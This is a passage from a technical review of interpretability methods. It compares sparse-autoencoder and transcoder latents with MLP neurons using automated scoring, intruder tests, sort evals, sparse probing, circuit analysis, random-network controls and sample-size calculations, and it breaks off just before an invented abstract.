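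The nonlinear functions in a random network may add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer MLP and trained SAEs on the outputs. The SAEs had nearly the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy whether the inputs had sparse structure or were plain Gaussian noise. Passing word vectors through a random MLP also made them easier to reconstruct sparsely. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know how much of their main result comes from random networks preserving the text's structure and how much from adding to it.

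### The missing control for neurons

If a dictionary can reach high scores by sorting the text, a latent's score may describe the data more than the network. Some of the latents' lead over neurons could then appear in any network. Testing this requires four averages: the scores of latents and of neurons, each in a trained and in a randomised network. The gain from training is

$$G = \bar S_{\text{trained network}} - \bar S_{\text{randomised network}},$$

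calculated separately for latents and neurons. As an invented example, suppose latents average 0.80 in the trained network and 0.75 in the randomised one, while neurons average 0.65 and 0.52. The latents lead by 0.15 in the trained network, but their gain is only 0.05, compared with 0.13 for the neurons. The latents would be easier to describe, but the neurons' scores would depend more on what the network had learned.

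Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran this comparison. Both groups scored latents from the residual stream, which has no matching neurons, and the second group says it has not run its baselines on transcoders. Paulo and colleagues scored neurons only in trained networks.

The closest evidence comes from *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searches for features in small groups of raw coordinates without training a dictionary. It repeated the search on randomly initialised versions of three models. Feature AUCs fell from 0.80 to 0.61 in Qwen 3.5-4B, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemma 3-4B and from 0.84 to 0.68 in Mistral 7B. None of 175 features reached the required 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in Mistral. The paper attributes the random versions' scores above 0.5 to similarities between token embeddings that survive random projection.

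The results suggest that raw coordinates depend more on training than latents do, although these groups of coordinates are not single MLP neurons and the scores don't come from written descriptions. Such a difference would make sense, because a neuron in a random network responds to a random mixture of its inputs, while a dictionary trained on that network can undo much of the mixing.

A dictionary could still have captured what the network learned even if its latents show only a small gain. The random network's dictionary could fill up with single-word latents, and the trained network's with more abstract latents that are equally easy to describe. The average scores would then be the same even though the latents differed, which is what the entropy results indicate. Heap and colleagues accept this, saying that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones and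 that the average score is a poor way to show it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

A more basic reply is that an interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a unit fires. The researchers who introduced these scores didn't design them to test whether the network had learned the pattern. A latent that fires on "papers" in a random network should score highly, because the description is correct. Heap and colleagues add that a random network still performs a simple computation, passing on the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this computation faithfully.

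This reply holds for the claim that latents are easier to describe than neurons, but not for Cunningham and colleagues' further step of connecting high scores with the directions a network uses to represent information. A latent that detects "papers" equally well before and after training is weak evidence for that step, because the word was already in the input.

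## Comparisons that need no written explanation

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores all depend on a written description, which can put polysemantic neurons at a disadvantage. Some researchers avoid descriptions by showing a judge the texts that activate a unit, looking for units that detect a given concept, or counting how many units the model needs for a task.

### Intruder tests

In an intruder test, like the one in the Boltz-1 study of protein latents, a judge has to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a unit from several that do. Researchers first used the idea on topic models, which group words by subject, by asking people to spot a word that didn't belong in a group. Paulo and Belrose adapted it to the latents of a language model in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can tell its activating texts from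 others, even if its meaning is hard to put into words.

One intruder-detection test used four SAEs trained on MLP outputs in SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Each question included four 32-token texts from one decile (tenth) of a latent's activation distribution, plus an intruder, a text that activated other latents but not this one. The active tokens were marked in the four texts, and about as many random tokens were marked in the intruder so that the marks didn't give it away. A judge had to pick the intruder from the five texts, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

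The researchers acted as the human judges and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 latents. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, which were mostly higher. On 40 latents, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. The correlations on these 40 latents are rough because each person answered only three to five questions per latent. A weak judge can ruin the test; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was right only 27% of the time.

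The scores that use descriptions agreed less well with the human judges than an intruder test judged by Claude did. Across the 56 latents, the correlation with human intruder accuracy was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.50 for detection and 0.84 for Claude's intruder test. Part of this gap arises because Claude did the same task as the people. Still, a correlation of 0.50 means that detection accounts for only a quarter of the variation in human intruder accuracy.

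Accuracy also depended on how strongly the texts activated the latent. People were right 78% of the time on the strongest activations, and the judges did up to 20 percentage points worse on the weakest decile than on the strongest. Accuracy on the latents with the highest overall scores stayed above 75% in every decile, so weak activations are not always noise.

The test can miss a change of meaning across the activation range because all four activating texts come from one decile. The invented neuron's strongest tenth of activating texts are French, and its other activating texts contain closing brackets. Every decile contains only one kind of text, so a good judge finds every intruder and the neuron scores 100% despite its two unrelated meanings. The same neuron scored 0.55 on detection with the description "French text".

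Paulo and Belrose also ran a variant that can expose such changes. All five texts activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. If a latent had one meaning and was simply on or off, a judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when the intruder came from the weakest decile and the other texts from the strongest. When the intruder was strong and the others weak, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the weakly active texts had so little in common that one of them looked like the intruder. They conclude that most of these latents cannot be both on/off and limited to one meaning.

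They also tried a method that needs less compute, in which a small text-embedding model replaces the judge and measures whether activating texts resemble one another more than they resemble other texts. Its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. They suspect that the embedding model gives too little weight to the marked tokens.

The study tested no neurons, so its results validate the method but don't show which kind of unit would score higher. An intruder test also needs texts in which the unit never activates, so a neuron without a threshold would cause the same problem here as in detection.

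### Sort evals

In a sort eval, the judge sees texts that activate unit A, texts that activate unit B and one further text, and decides which of the two units the further text activates. Guessing is right half the time. The test doesn't need a separate set of texts that don't activate the unit. It comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used it to compare neurons with transcoder latents.

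They ran the test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using Google's published transcoder for that layer. They split each neuron by sign and kept only the most active units on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128 in most of their experiments. They recorded neurons and latents on the same 10 million tokens, and never paired a neuron with a latent. In each trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts for each of the two units and one more excerpt to sort. The excerpts were up to 40 tokens long and centred on the token with the strongest activation.

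The researchers chose the ten excerpts in two ways. With top sampling, they took the ten that activated the unit most. With quantile sampling, they ranked all the unit's stored excerpts by peak activation, divided them into ten equal groups and took one at random from each.

With top sampling, the neurons scored about as well as the latents, but with quantile sampling they fell noticeably behind. The paper reports this decline for larger values of $k$, which let in weaker activations. It presents the accuracies in a chart and summarises them in words. Each configuration had 500 trials, so an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.013, and two configurations would have to differ by nearly 0.04 for the difference to be clearly more than chance. Either the neurons or the latents could therefore have a small lead under top sampling.

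This result suggests that the choice of activating texts explains part of the disagreement between Paulo and colleagues and Ye and colleagues. Those two studies differ in many other ways, but when Shabalin and Piotrowski changed only the sampling, the latents' lead appeared.

A simple calculation shows how harshly each kind of test treats a polysemantic unit. Suppose a unit has $m$ equally common, unrelated meanings, and the judge always recognises when two texts share a meaning. In the sort eval, the judge is right if at least one of the ten excerpts shares its meaning with the text to be sorted, and otherwise guesses. The accuracy is

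$$1-\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1m\right)^{10}.$$

In the intruder test, the judge picks at random among the texts that match no other text. With two meanings, the four activating texts all share one meaning with probability 1/8, split two and two with probability 3/8, and split three and one with probability 1/2. The judge can be wrong only on a three-and-one split, where the single text looks as odd as the intruder and the judge picks correctly half the time. The accuracy is therefore $\frac18+\frac38+\frac12\cdot\frac12 = 0.75$. The last column gives the balanced detection accuracy of a description that mentions only one of the meanings.

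| Number of meanings | Sort eval | Intruder test | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A sort eval hardly penalises a unit with two meanings, so the neurons' good scores on the texts that activate them most strongly don't show that each has a single meaning, even on those texts. The neurons score worse on texts from their whole activation range. Since a few clear meanings would barely lower a neuron's score, its weaker activations probably mix many meanings or follow no pattern that the judge could see.

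### Concepts chosen in advance

Sparse probing needs no descriptions either. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as sentiment, language, computer code and toxicity. For each task, they chose the units whose average activity differed most between the two groups of texts and trained a simple classifier on those units. They repeated this at every layer and kept the best layer.

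With one unit per task, neurons had a higher mean AUC than the transcoder in all eight models, by 0.011 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 0.071 (Gemma 2 2B). In an appendix that compares nine pairs of models and dictionaries, neurons did better on 70 to 87 of the 113 tasks and dictionaries on 6 to 18, with no clear winner on the rest. The appendix also gives a lead of 0.040 for Llama, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The gap shrinks when the classifier can use more units, and with 16 units per task it is 0.014 in Llama.

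Sparsity may work against the latents in this test. AUC counts a tie between two texts as half a success, and a sparse latent is zero on most texts. If a latent never fires on texts without the concept and fires on a share $h$ of the texts with it, then

$$\text{AUC} = h + \tfrac12(1-h) = \tfrac12(1+h).$$

A latent that has no false alarms but misses 30% of the relevant texts scores 0.85. A neuron without a threshold has a different value on every text, so it can also rank the texts on which it is weakly active. The paper's main text says the neurons were thresholded, but its description of the method mentions only the split by sign. If the neurons weren't thresholded, some of their lead may come from ranking these weakly activating texts.

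The tasks the transcoders won were consistently about two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built 1,500 tasks on phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors". Each task has 1,600 texts that contain the phrase and 1,600 hard negatives, half of which lack the first word and half the second. This is one of the few comparisons of neurons and latents in which the inactive texts closely resemble the active ones.

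Latents clearly outperformed neurons. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using one unit had a mean AUC of 0.96 to 0.99 with latents and 0.85 to 0.89 with neurons. Neurons reached 0.98 or 0.99 only when the classifier could use eight of them. The text that most activated the chosen unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of phrases with latents and 0.0% with neurons.

But the advantage depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the chosen latent passed this check for 21.7% of phrases, and the chosen neuron for 0.6%. These latents came from a transcoder whose training objective also requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own. An ordinary transcoder for the same model had a similar AUC but passed for only 2.6% of phrases.

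Some of the dictionaries' lead on narrow concepts may also come from having more units to choose from. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs. Those MLPs have about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, and the model's neurons passed the check for 20.1% of phrases.

Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that a unit can do well in sparse probing by tracking something that only correlates with the concept. They conclude that the method is unsuitable for finding out which concepts a unit represents. The neurons' wins on the 113 tasks show that single neurons carry useful information about many broad concepts, but not that someone reading a neuron's texts would recognise those concepts.

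### Replacing the layer with neurons

Researchers can also compare two sets of units by how well each can stand in for the MLP block. In the experiments of Shabalin and Piotrowski, thresholded neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders, though not the block's output, once a trained linear map had corrected that output:

$$\hat y = W y + b ,$$

where $y$ is the output computed from the kept neurons alone. The researchers trained $W$ and $b$ for 10,000 steps to reduce both the reconstruction error and the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Letting the correction also read the block's input lowered the reconstruction error further but didn't improve the predictions. The researchers infer that transcoders spend part of their capacity on structure that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

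The comparison is uneven because the correction for neurons was learned directly from the model's predictions, and the paper doesn't describe a similar adjustment for the transcoders. Tuning the transcoders in the same way might reduce or reverse the neurons' lead.

The same paper reports a result less favourable to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how the model reached its answers on 30 prompts and measured how complete the resulting graphs were. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders gave more complete graphs than thresholded neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents did not.

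### Latents that copy neurons

A transcoder's latents and the neurons of the block it replaces are not always different units. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if it reads nearly the same direction from the input as some neuron and writes nearly the same direction to the output. Let $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{gate}}$ be a gated neuron's two input weight vectors and $w_{\text{down}}$ its output vector, so that its positive and negative halves respond most to $w_{\text{up}} \pm w_{\text{gate}}$. A latent with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ is a neuron feature if, for the same neuron,

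$$|\cos(e,\; w_{\text{up}} \pm w_{\text{gate}})| > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\cos(d,\; w_{\text{down}})| > \tau ,$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.6 or 0.7. Random directions almost never match this closely.

Neuron features are usually a minority of the dictionary but produce much of its activity in later layers. The table gives two measurements for some of the 13 public transcoders examined. The two middle columns use the looser threshold of 0.6 at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last column uses a threshold of 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers.

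| Model | Share of latents | Share of firings | Share of firings, stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 58% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 64% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 74% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 83% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 57% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 39.4% | 65% | 34% |

On the stricter measure, neuron features produce more than half of the firings in seven of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share is 14%, in Qwen 3 1.7B. The shares are mostly lower in early layers. Neuron features therefore account for over half of late-layer activity in many transcoders, but this depends on the threshold, the model and the layers.

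If 60% of a transcoder's firings come from latents that copy neurons, an average that weights each firing equally mostly compares neurons with their own copies. The copies have nearly the same directions as the neurons, so if they score higher, a likely reason is that their learned thresholds remove the weaker and more mixed activations.

The latents without a matching neuron are harder to interpret as parts of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the latents that appeared in both. With about 32,000 latents per transcoder and 64 active per token, 9,800 latents recurred, and 7,600 of them (78%) were neuron features, meaning latents with a matching neuron. With a million latents, 22,000 recurred, of which 10,500 (48%) were neuron features. At both sizes, more than 90%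 of the neuron features recurred. In a pair of SAEs trained on the same block's output, 83% of neuron features recurred, compared with 1.2% of the other latents.

However, those dictionaries all keep a fixed number of latents on each token, whereas each latent in a JumpReLU transcoder has its own learned threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents each and found about 67,000 latents that recurred. Only about 13,000 latents were neuron features, so these make up at most a fifth of the recurring ones. The two researchers do not explain the rest. Most of the public transcoders in their study, including Google's, use JumpReLU, so it would be wrong to conclude that transcoders in general reliably find little beyond the neurons.

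Some latents may fail to recur because of how the researchers trained the transcoders. In their fixed-number transcoders, the encoders of latents without a matching neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions after training. Encoders that start in different directions in two runs and move only partway would end in different directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents moved far from where they started.

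The researchers also checked whether latents respond to small changes in the input as the MLP block does. They compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the block, which give the effect of each input coordinate on each output coordinate. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other latents together. The thresholded neurons matched the block at least as well as the full transcoder did.

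A latent that matches no neuron can still be easy to understand, and the phrase detectors are one example. Another comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 responded to the Russian word. One fires on "red" and on "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had two latents whose strongest texts contained only the word "red". The researchers could approximate the output direction of one of them as a sum of four neurons' output directions:

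$$d \approx 0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4 ,$$

where $n_1$ belongs to the neuron for "red" and "transparent" and $n_2$ to the one for colour words. The cosine similarity was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. Here the transcoder appears to combine several polysemantic neurons into a unit with one meaning, which is what its advocates hope for. Shabalin and Piotrowski present it as preliminary evidence from a single prompt.

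They list several other limits. They ran no systematic human evaluation, so all their quantitative claims about interpretability rest on automated measures, and a single model judged the sort evals. They studied base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and used mostly English text. They also looked only at strong activations on single tokens, so their favourable results for neurons apply to the top of the activation range, where neurons did best in the sort evals.

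### Small circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that together reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. Arora and colleagues compared how many neurons and how many SAE latents a circuit needs for subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They used four sentence patterns, some of which place another noun between the subject and the verb. They selected each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others.

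To test a circuit $C$, they replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and measured $m$, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit replaced. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit's units and keeping the rest, and used the same formula to calculate a score that they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that nothing outside it can do the task.

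The results depend on the method used to rank the units. The baseline method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging gradients at several steps between an altered input and the original. With this method, circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were far smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

They then switched to a method called RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. It treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, so that a neuron's activation becomes $a = s\,g\,u$, where $s$ is a constant and $g$ and $u$ are linear functions of the input $x$. Leaving out constant offsets, multiplying the input by the gradient gives

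$$x\cdot\nabla a = s\,(u\,g + g\,u) = 2a ,$$

which counts the activation twice, once for each factor. RelP therefore divides by two at every such product. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the remaining gap to the SAE latents closed. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position, and the researchers count the same neuron at two positions as two units. They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

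A small circuit doesn't require interpretable units. The unit count measures how many units the model needs for one task, regardless of what they do on other texts. The invented neuron that fires on French and on closing brackets could be essential to a circuit for translating into French. The test sentences would contain no brackets, so its response to brackets wouldn't affect the count.

Clearer units can make a circuit larger. Suppose one neuron fires on all plural nouns and also on dates, while a dictionary has separate latents for plural professions, plural animals and 20 other kinds of plural. A circuit for agreement might need 22 latents instead of one neuron, even though each latent is easier to describe.

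Many neurons can belong to a circuit without helping to explain it in words. Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers a question that requires it to work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The method returned 257 neurons with a large effect. The researchers picked out by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The other 234 were also part of the circuit but did not help to explain it. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

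Some neurons in the agreement circuits make sense once the task is known. The positive side of one neuron fires at the end of noun phrases that take a plural verb, such as two names joined by "and". Its automatic description mentions specific names but not the grammatical pattern. The negative side fires on plural verbs and nouns in languages other than English. A reader who starts from the circuit can see that both sides concern the plural, but an explainer given only the top texts may miss this. Arora and colleagues didn't score the neurons and the SAE latents for interpretability, so equal circuit sizes don't show that the two are equally easy to understand.

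Unlike intruder tests and sort evals, circuits provide evidence that the network uses a unit. Arora and colleagues changed the strength of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group across 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, this made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

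## How to run and report a fair comparison

The order of choices matters when comparing latents with neurons, because each choice constrains the next. For example, a researcher can't match firing rates before deciding whether a gated neuron counts as one unit or two. The defaults below suit the most common case, a dictionary trained on one MLP block whose latents are scored automatically.

### The procedure

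1. Write down the claim, the main score and the smallest gap that would matter before scoring anything, because later analyses offer many chances to find a gap by luck. The default claim is that descriptions of latents predict activity better than descriptions of neurons that fire equally often. Someone who only wants to know which units are easier to read can use the unmatched gap instead.
2. Take latents and neurons from the same layer and site, because location alone can change a score. The neurons are the block's hidden activations, and the dictionary is an SAE trained on those activations or a transcoder that replaces the block.
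3. Split each gated neuron by sign, because its positive and negative activations occur on nearly unrelated inputs. Leave ReLU neurons whole.
4. Threshold the neurons and pair units by density, because rare units have an easier test. With $N$ gated neurons and $M$ latents, keep the $k = \text{L0}\cdot 2N/M$ most active split neurons on each token, which matches the mean densities. Then pair each latent with a neuron whose density is within a factor of 1.25 of its own, because equal means can hide very different spreads.
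5. Draw latents at random from the whole dictionary, including dead ones, and draw each partner at random from the neurons that qualify. Log how many latents never fired, fired too rarely to score or had no partner, because the average describes only the others.
6. Use one corpus, one text length and the same activation quantiles for both sides, so that neither side gets easier texts. By default, collect activations on 10 million tokens and cut texts of 32 tokens. Show the explainer four active texts from each tenth of the unit's activation distribution, and give the scorer ten different ones from each tenth.
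7. Add 50 random inactive texts and 50 hard negatives per unit, because random texts rarely expose a description that is too broad. Choose the hard negatives with the same text-embedding model for both sides, and use the neuron's value before thresholding to check that it is really inactive.
8. Score every unit with detection and fuzzing, and with a sort eval or an intruder test on texts from the whole activation range, because a single written description puts polysemantic neurons at a disadvantage. Use the same explainer, scorer and prompt for both sides, and let descriptions list several meanings.
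9. Run the random controls on both sides, because a control on latents alone can't show where a gap comes from. Shuffle the descriptions among the units, score an untrained dictionary, and repeat the whole comparison on a network with randomised weights and a new dictionary.
10. Report the gap by density band and by activation quantile, with confidence intervals, and state how much of the layer's variance and loss each set of units covers. An average without these can hide where the gap lies and how much activity has no description.

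Some of the defaults come from tests by Paulo and colleagues on latents. Descriptions written from texts in all ten activation deciles had a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for descriptions written from only the most strongly activating texts. The score was 0.73 when the explainer saw ten texts, 0.76 when it saw 40, and 0.75 when it saw 60. Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version, as either explainer or scorer, lowered both fuzzing and detection scores to 0.70. A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B seems to be enough, because descriptions written by people for 100 latents scored no higher on these two tests.

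A fair comparison includes both detection and fuzzing scores because the two can disagree sharply. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose description, roughly "verbs that link a subject to more information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right words when they were marked, but so many sentences contain such a verb that the description couldn't pick out the texts that activate the latent. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.73.

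### How many units and texts

The number of units depends on how much scores vary between them. For the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the middle half of the detection scores in the study by Paulo and colleagues runs from 0.63 to 0.85. In a normal distribution, the middle half spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about $0.22/1.35 \approx 0.163$. To detect a true gap $\delta$ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs

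$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

units on each side, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A gap of 0.03 requires about 460.

Scores for the top-32 neurons in the same study varied less. The middle half fall between 0.53 and 0.64, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08. The last column of the table uses standard deviations of 0.08 for the neurons and 0.163 for the latents.

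| Gap to detect | Units per side, equal spread | Units per side, neurons vary less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 170 | 105 |
| 0.03 | 460 | 290 |
| 0.02 | 1,040 | 650 |
| 0.01 | 4,200 | 2,600 |

Planning with the larger figures is safer, because well-matched neurons may vary as much as latents do. The table also shows that small samples can miss real differences. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE. If their scores varied as much as these, a comparison between two of their SAEs would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.065 or more.

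Each score is itself an estimate. A unit with a true accuracy of 0.74, tested on 200 texts, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times 0.26}{200}} \approx 0.03 .$$

This noise is already part of the spread of 0.163 and accounts for less than 4% of the variance. The rest is real variation between units, so more texts per unit would barely make the average more precise. Reducing the number to 20 texts per unit would raise the required number of units only from about 460 to about 615, and would cut the amount of text the scorer reads by almost nine tenths. However, each unit's score would have a standard error of 0.10, there would be only one active text for each tenth of the activation range, and the few negative texts would rarely show that a description is too broad.

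A researcher has to draw more units than will be scored, because some activate in too few texts. Van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 latents at random from a Pythia-160M SAE and ran them on 320,000 tokens of the Pile. Of these, 258 were active in at least one text, but only 143 in ten or more. At that rate, a researcher who needs 460 scored latents would have to draw about 970. Collecting activations on more text would lower that number and keep more of the rare latents in the average.

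Breaking the result down by density band reduces precision more than breaking it down by activation quantile. Each unit falls into only one density band, so with five bands of 92 pairs each, only gaps of about 0.07 or more within a band can be reliably detected. Activation quantiles split each unit's texts, so all 460 units contribute to every quantile. Both breakdowns add tests. With five bands and ten quantiles, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 54% if the tests were independent. The first step therefore fixes one main result.

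### What pairing by density changes

With paired units, the analysis uses the differences. If $L_i$ is the score of latent $i$ and $N_i$ that of its partner, the gap is the average of $d_i = L_i - N_i$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = (1-\rho)\,n ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of paired units and $n$ is the number from the unpaired formula.

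Pairing by density probably reduces the number of units needed only slightly. Cunningham and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.24 between a latent's score and the shape of its activations. If density predicts scores equally weakly for latents and neurons, and nothing else links the paired units, $\rho$ is about $0.24^2 \approx 0.06$, and the number of pairs needed falls from 460 to about 430. Pairing is useful because it removes the bias from unequal densities, which adding more units would not do.

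There may also be too few neurons to match each latent with a different one. Suppose 460 latents have to share 50 neurons with similarly low firing rates. The neurons' average then rests on 50 scores, and the smallest gap that the comparison can reliably detect grows from 0.03 to about 0.07. A standard error that treats the 460 differences as independent would understate the uncertainty, so the researcher should compute the confidence interval by resampling whole neurons, each with all its latents.

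Pairing also limits the result to latents that have a partner. If 30% of the sampled latents have no partner, the report should give that share and the unpaired latents' average score next to the matched gap.

### Why the pipeline has to vary too

A confidence interval based on units covers the luck of drawing units. It doesn't cover the corpus, the draw of texts, the explainer or the prompt, all of which stay the same for every unit in a run. A choice that raises both averages equally cancels out in the gap, but a choice that helps latents more than neurons doesn't. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the gap across reasonable versions of the pipeline, and $R$ the number of versions tried on the same units. Then

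$$\text{SE}(\text{gap}) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{R}} .$$

Suppose the gap between latents and neurons varies across pipeline versions with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.02. With 460 units per side and one version, the standard error of the gap is 0.023, about twice the 0.011 from sampling units alone. With five versions, it falls to 0.014. With one version, it would still be 0.02 even with unlimited units, which is too large to establish a gap of 0.03. The actual value of $\tau$ is unknown because the studies that varied the pipeline step by step scored only latents.

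Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for comparisons between SAEs. The researcher repeats the scoring several times, by default with new random draws of activating texts, and computes the intraclass correlation of the units' scores. They treat a correlation below 0.5 as poor. They also check whether the ten or twenty best-scoring units recur at least twice as often as chance would predict.

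These thresholds test whether individual units keep their scores, but an average can be reliable even when individual scores are not. If units' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.10, the intraclass correlation is only 0.2. But with 460 units per side, a gap of 0.03 between the latent and neuron averages would still be about four standard errors from zero. To compare latents with neurons, it is more useful to recompute this gap in every version and report all the values. The versions could be the default, a second draw of texts, a second corpus, a different explainer and a different scorer.

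### How published recommendations compare

Published advice covers many of these steps, though much of it concerns comparisons between dictionaries.

| Source | Recommendation | What the procedure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Use the MLP's hidden activations as the neurons | Matched densities and interpretability scores |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Split neurons by sign and keep about 50 per token, chosen within each layer | Matched densities as well as a similar L0 |
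| Paulo and colleagues | Score descriptions in more than one way | A test that needs no description |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Report the corpus, the sampling of texts, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability | The scorer, the inactive texts, the densities and the exclusions |
| Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues | Train three partly frozen dictionaries next to a new kind of SAE, with several seeds, and compare them on each measure | Random controls for neurons |
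| Heap and colleagues | Compare routinely with randomised networks and measure how abstract the latents are | Neuron scores in the randomised networks |

Keeping the top 50 or so neurons is a reasonable start, but one value of $k$ isn't enough. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at latents in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that copy a neuron. When such a latent was the most active one on a token, its neuron had a median rank of 12 among the neurons. When the latent ranked 32nd, its neuron's median rank was about 250, so a top-50 rule would usually remove the neuron while its copy in the dictionary stayed active. Repeating the comparison with $k$ equal to the dictionary's L0, and again with a few hundred neurons, shows whether the gap in interpretability depends on $k$.

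Random baselines need checking before use, because any dictionary would beat one that failed to train. For the baseline with fixed decoder directions, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues recommend random directions that follow the covariance of the network's activations. In one of their tests, an SAE of this kind explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on probing, which is chance level. Each baseline took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training all three takes few resources compared with scoring thousands of units.

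Arora and colleagues let a circuit of SAE latents include the reconstruction error as one of its units. No description covers the error, so researchers who count the latents in a circuit should report whether the count includes it.

### What each outcome would support

| Outcome | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| The gap holds at matched density, in every activation quantile and on both kinds of test, and is smaller in a randomised network | Latents are easier to understand than neurons that fire equally often, and part of the advantage depends on what the network learned |
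| The gap vanishes once density is matched | The dictionary's units are easier to describe because they are sparser; the scores give no evidence of better directions |
| The gap appears only at weak activations | Neurons are as clear as latents at their peaks, but latents keep their meaning further down the range |
| The gap appears only at strong activations | Latents have clearer peaks, but their weak activations are no easier to describe |
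| The gap vanishes with hard negatives | Descriptions of latents were too broad, and random texts hid this |
| The gap appears in detection and fuzzing but not in intruder tests or sort evals | Latents suit short descriptions better; their activating texts are not clearly more coherent |
| The gap is as large in a randomised network | Latents are easier to describe, but the gap is not evidence about what training taught the network |
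| The gap appears per latent but not per firing | A random latent is easier to describe than a random neuron, but a typical firing is not |
| The gap holds, but the latents cover much less of the layer | The dictionary describes a smaller part of the layer more clearly |
| The interval includes both zero and the smallest gap that matters | Neither side; the study was too small or the pipeline too variable |

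Several of these outcomes can occur together. If the gap halves at matched density and the remaining half also appears in a randomised network, the latents are somewhat easier to describe at equal sparsity, but the scores are still little evidence of what the network learned.

### Judging an invented abstract

Suppose a paper has this abstract:

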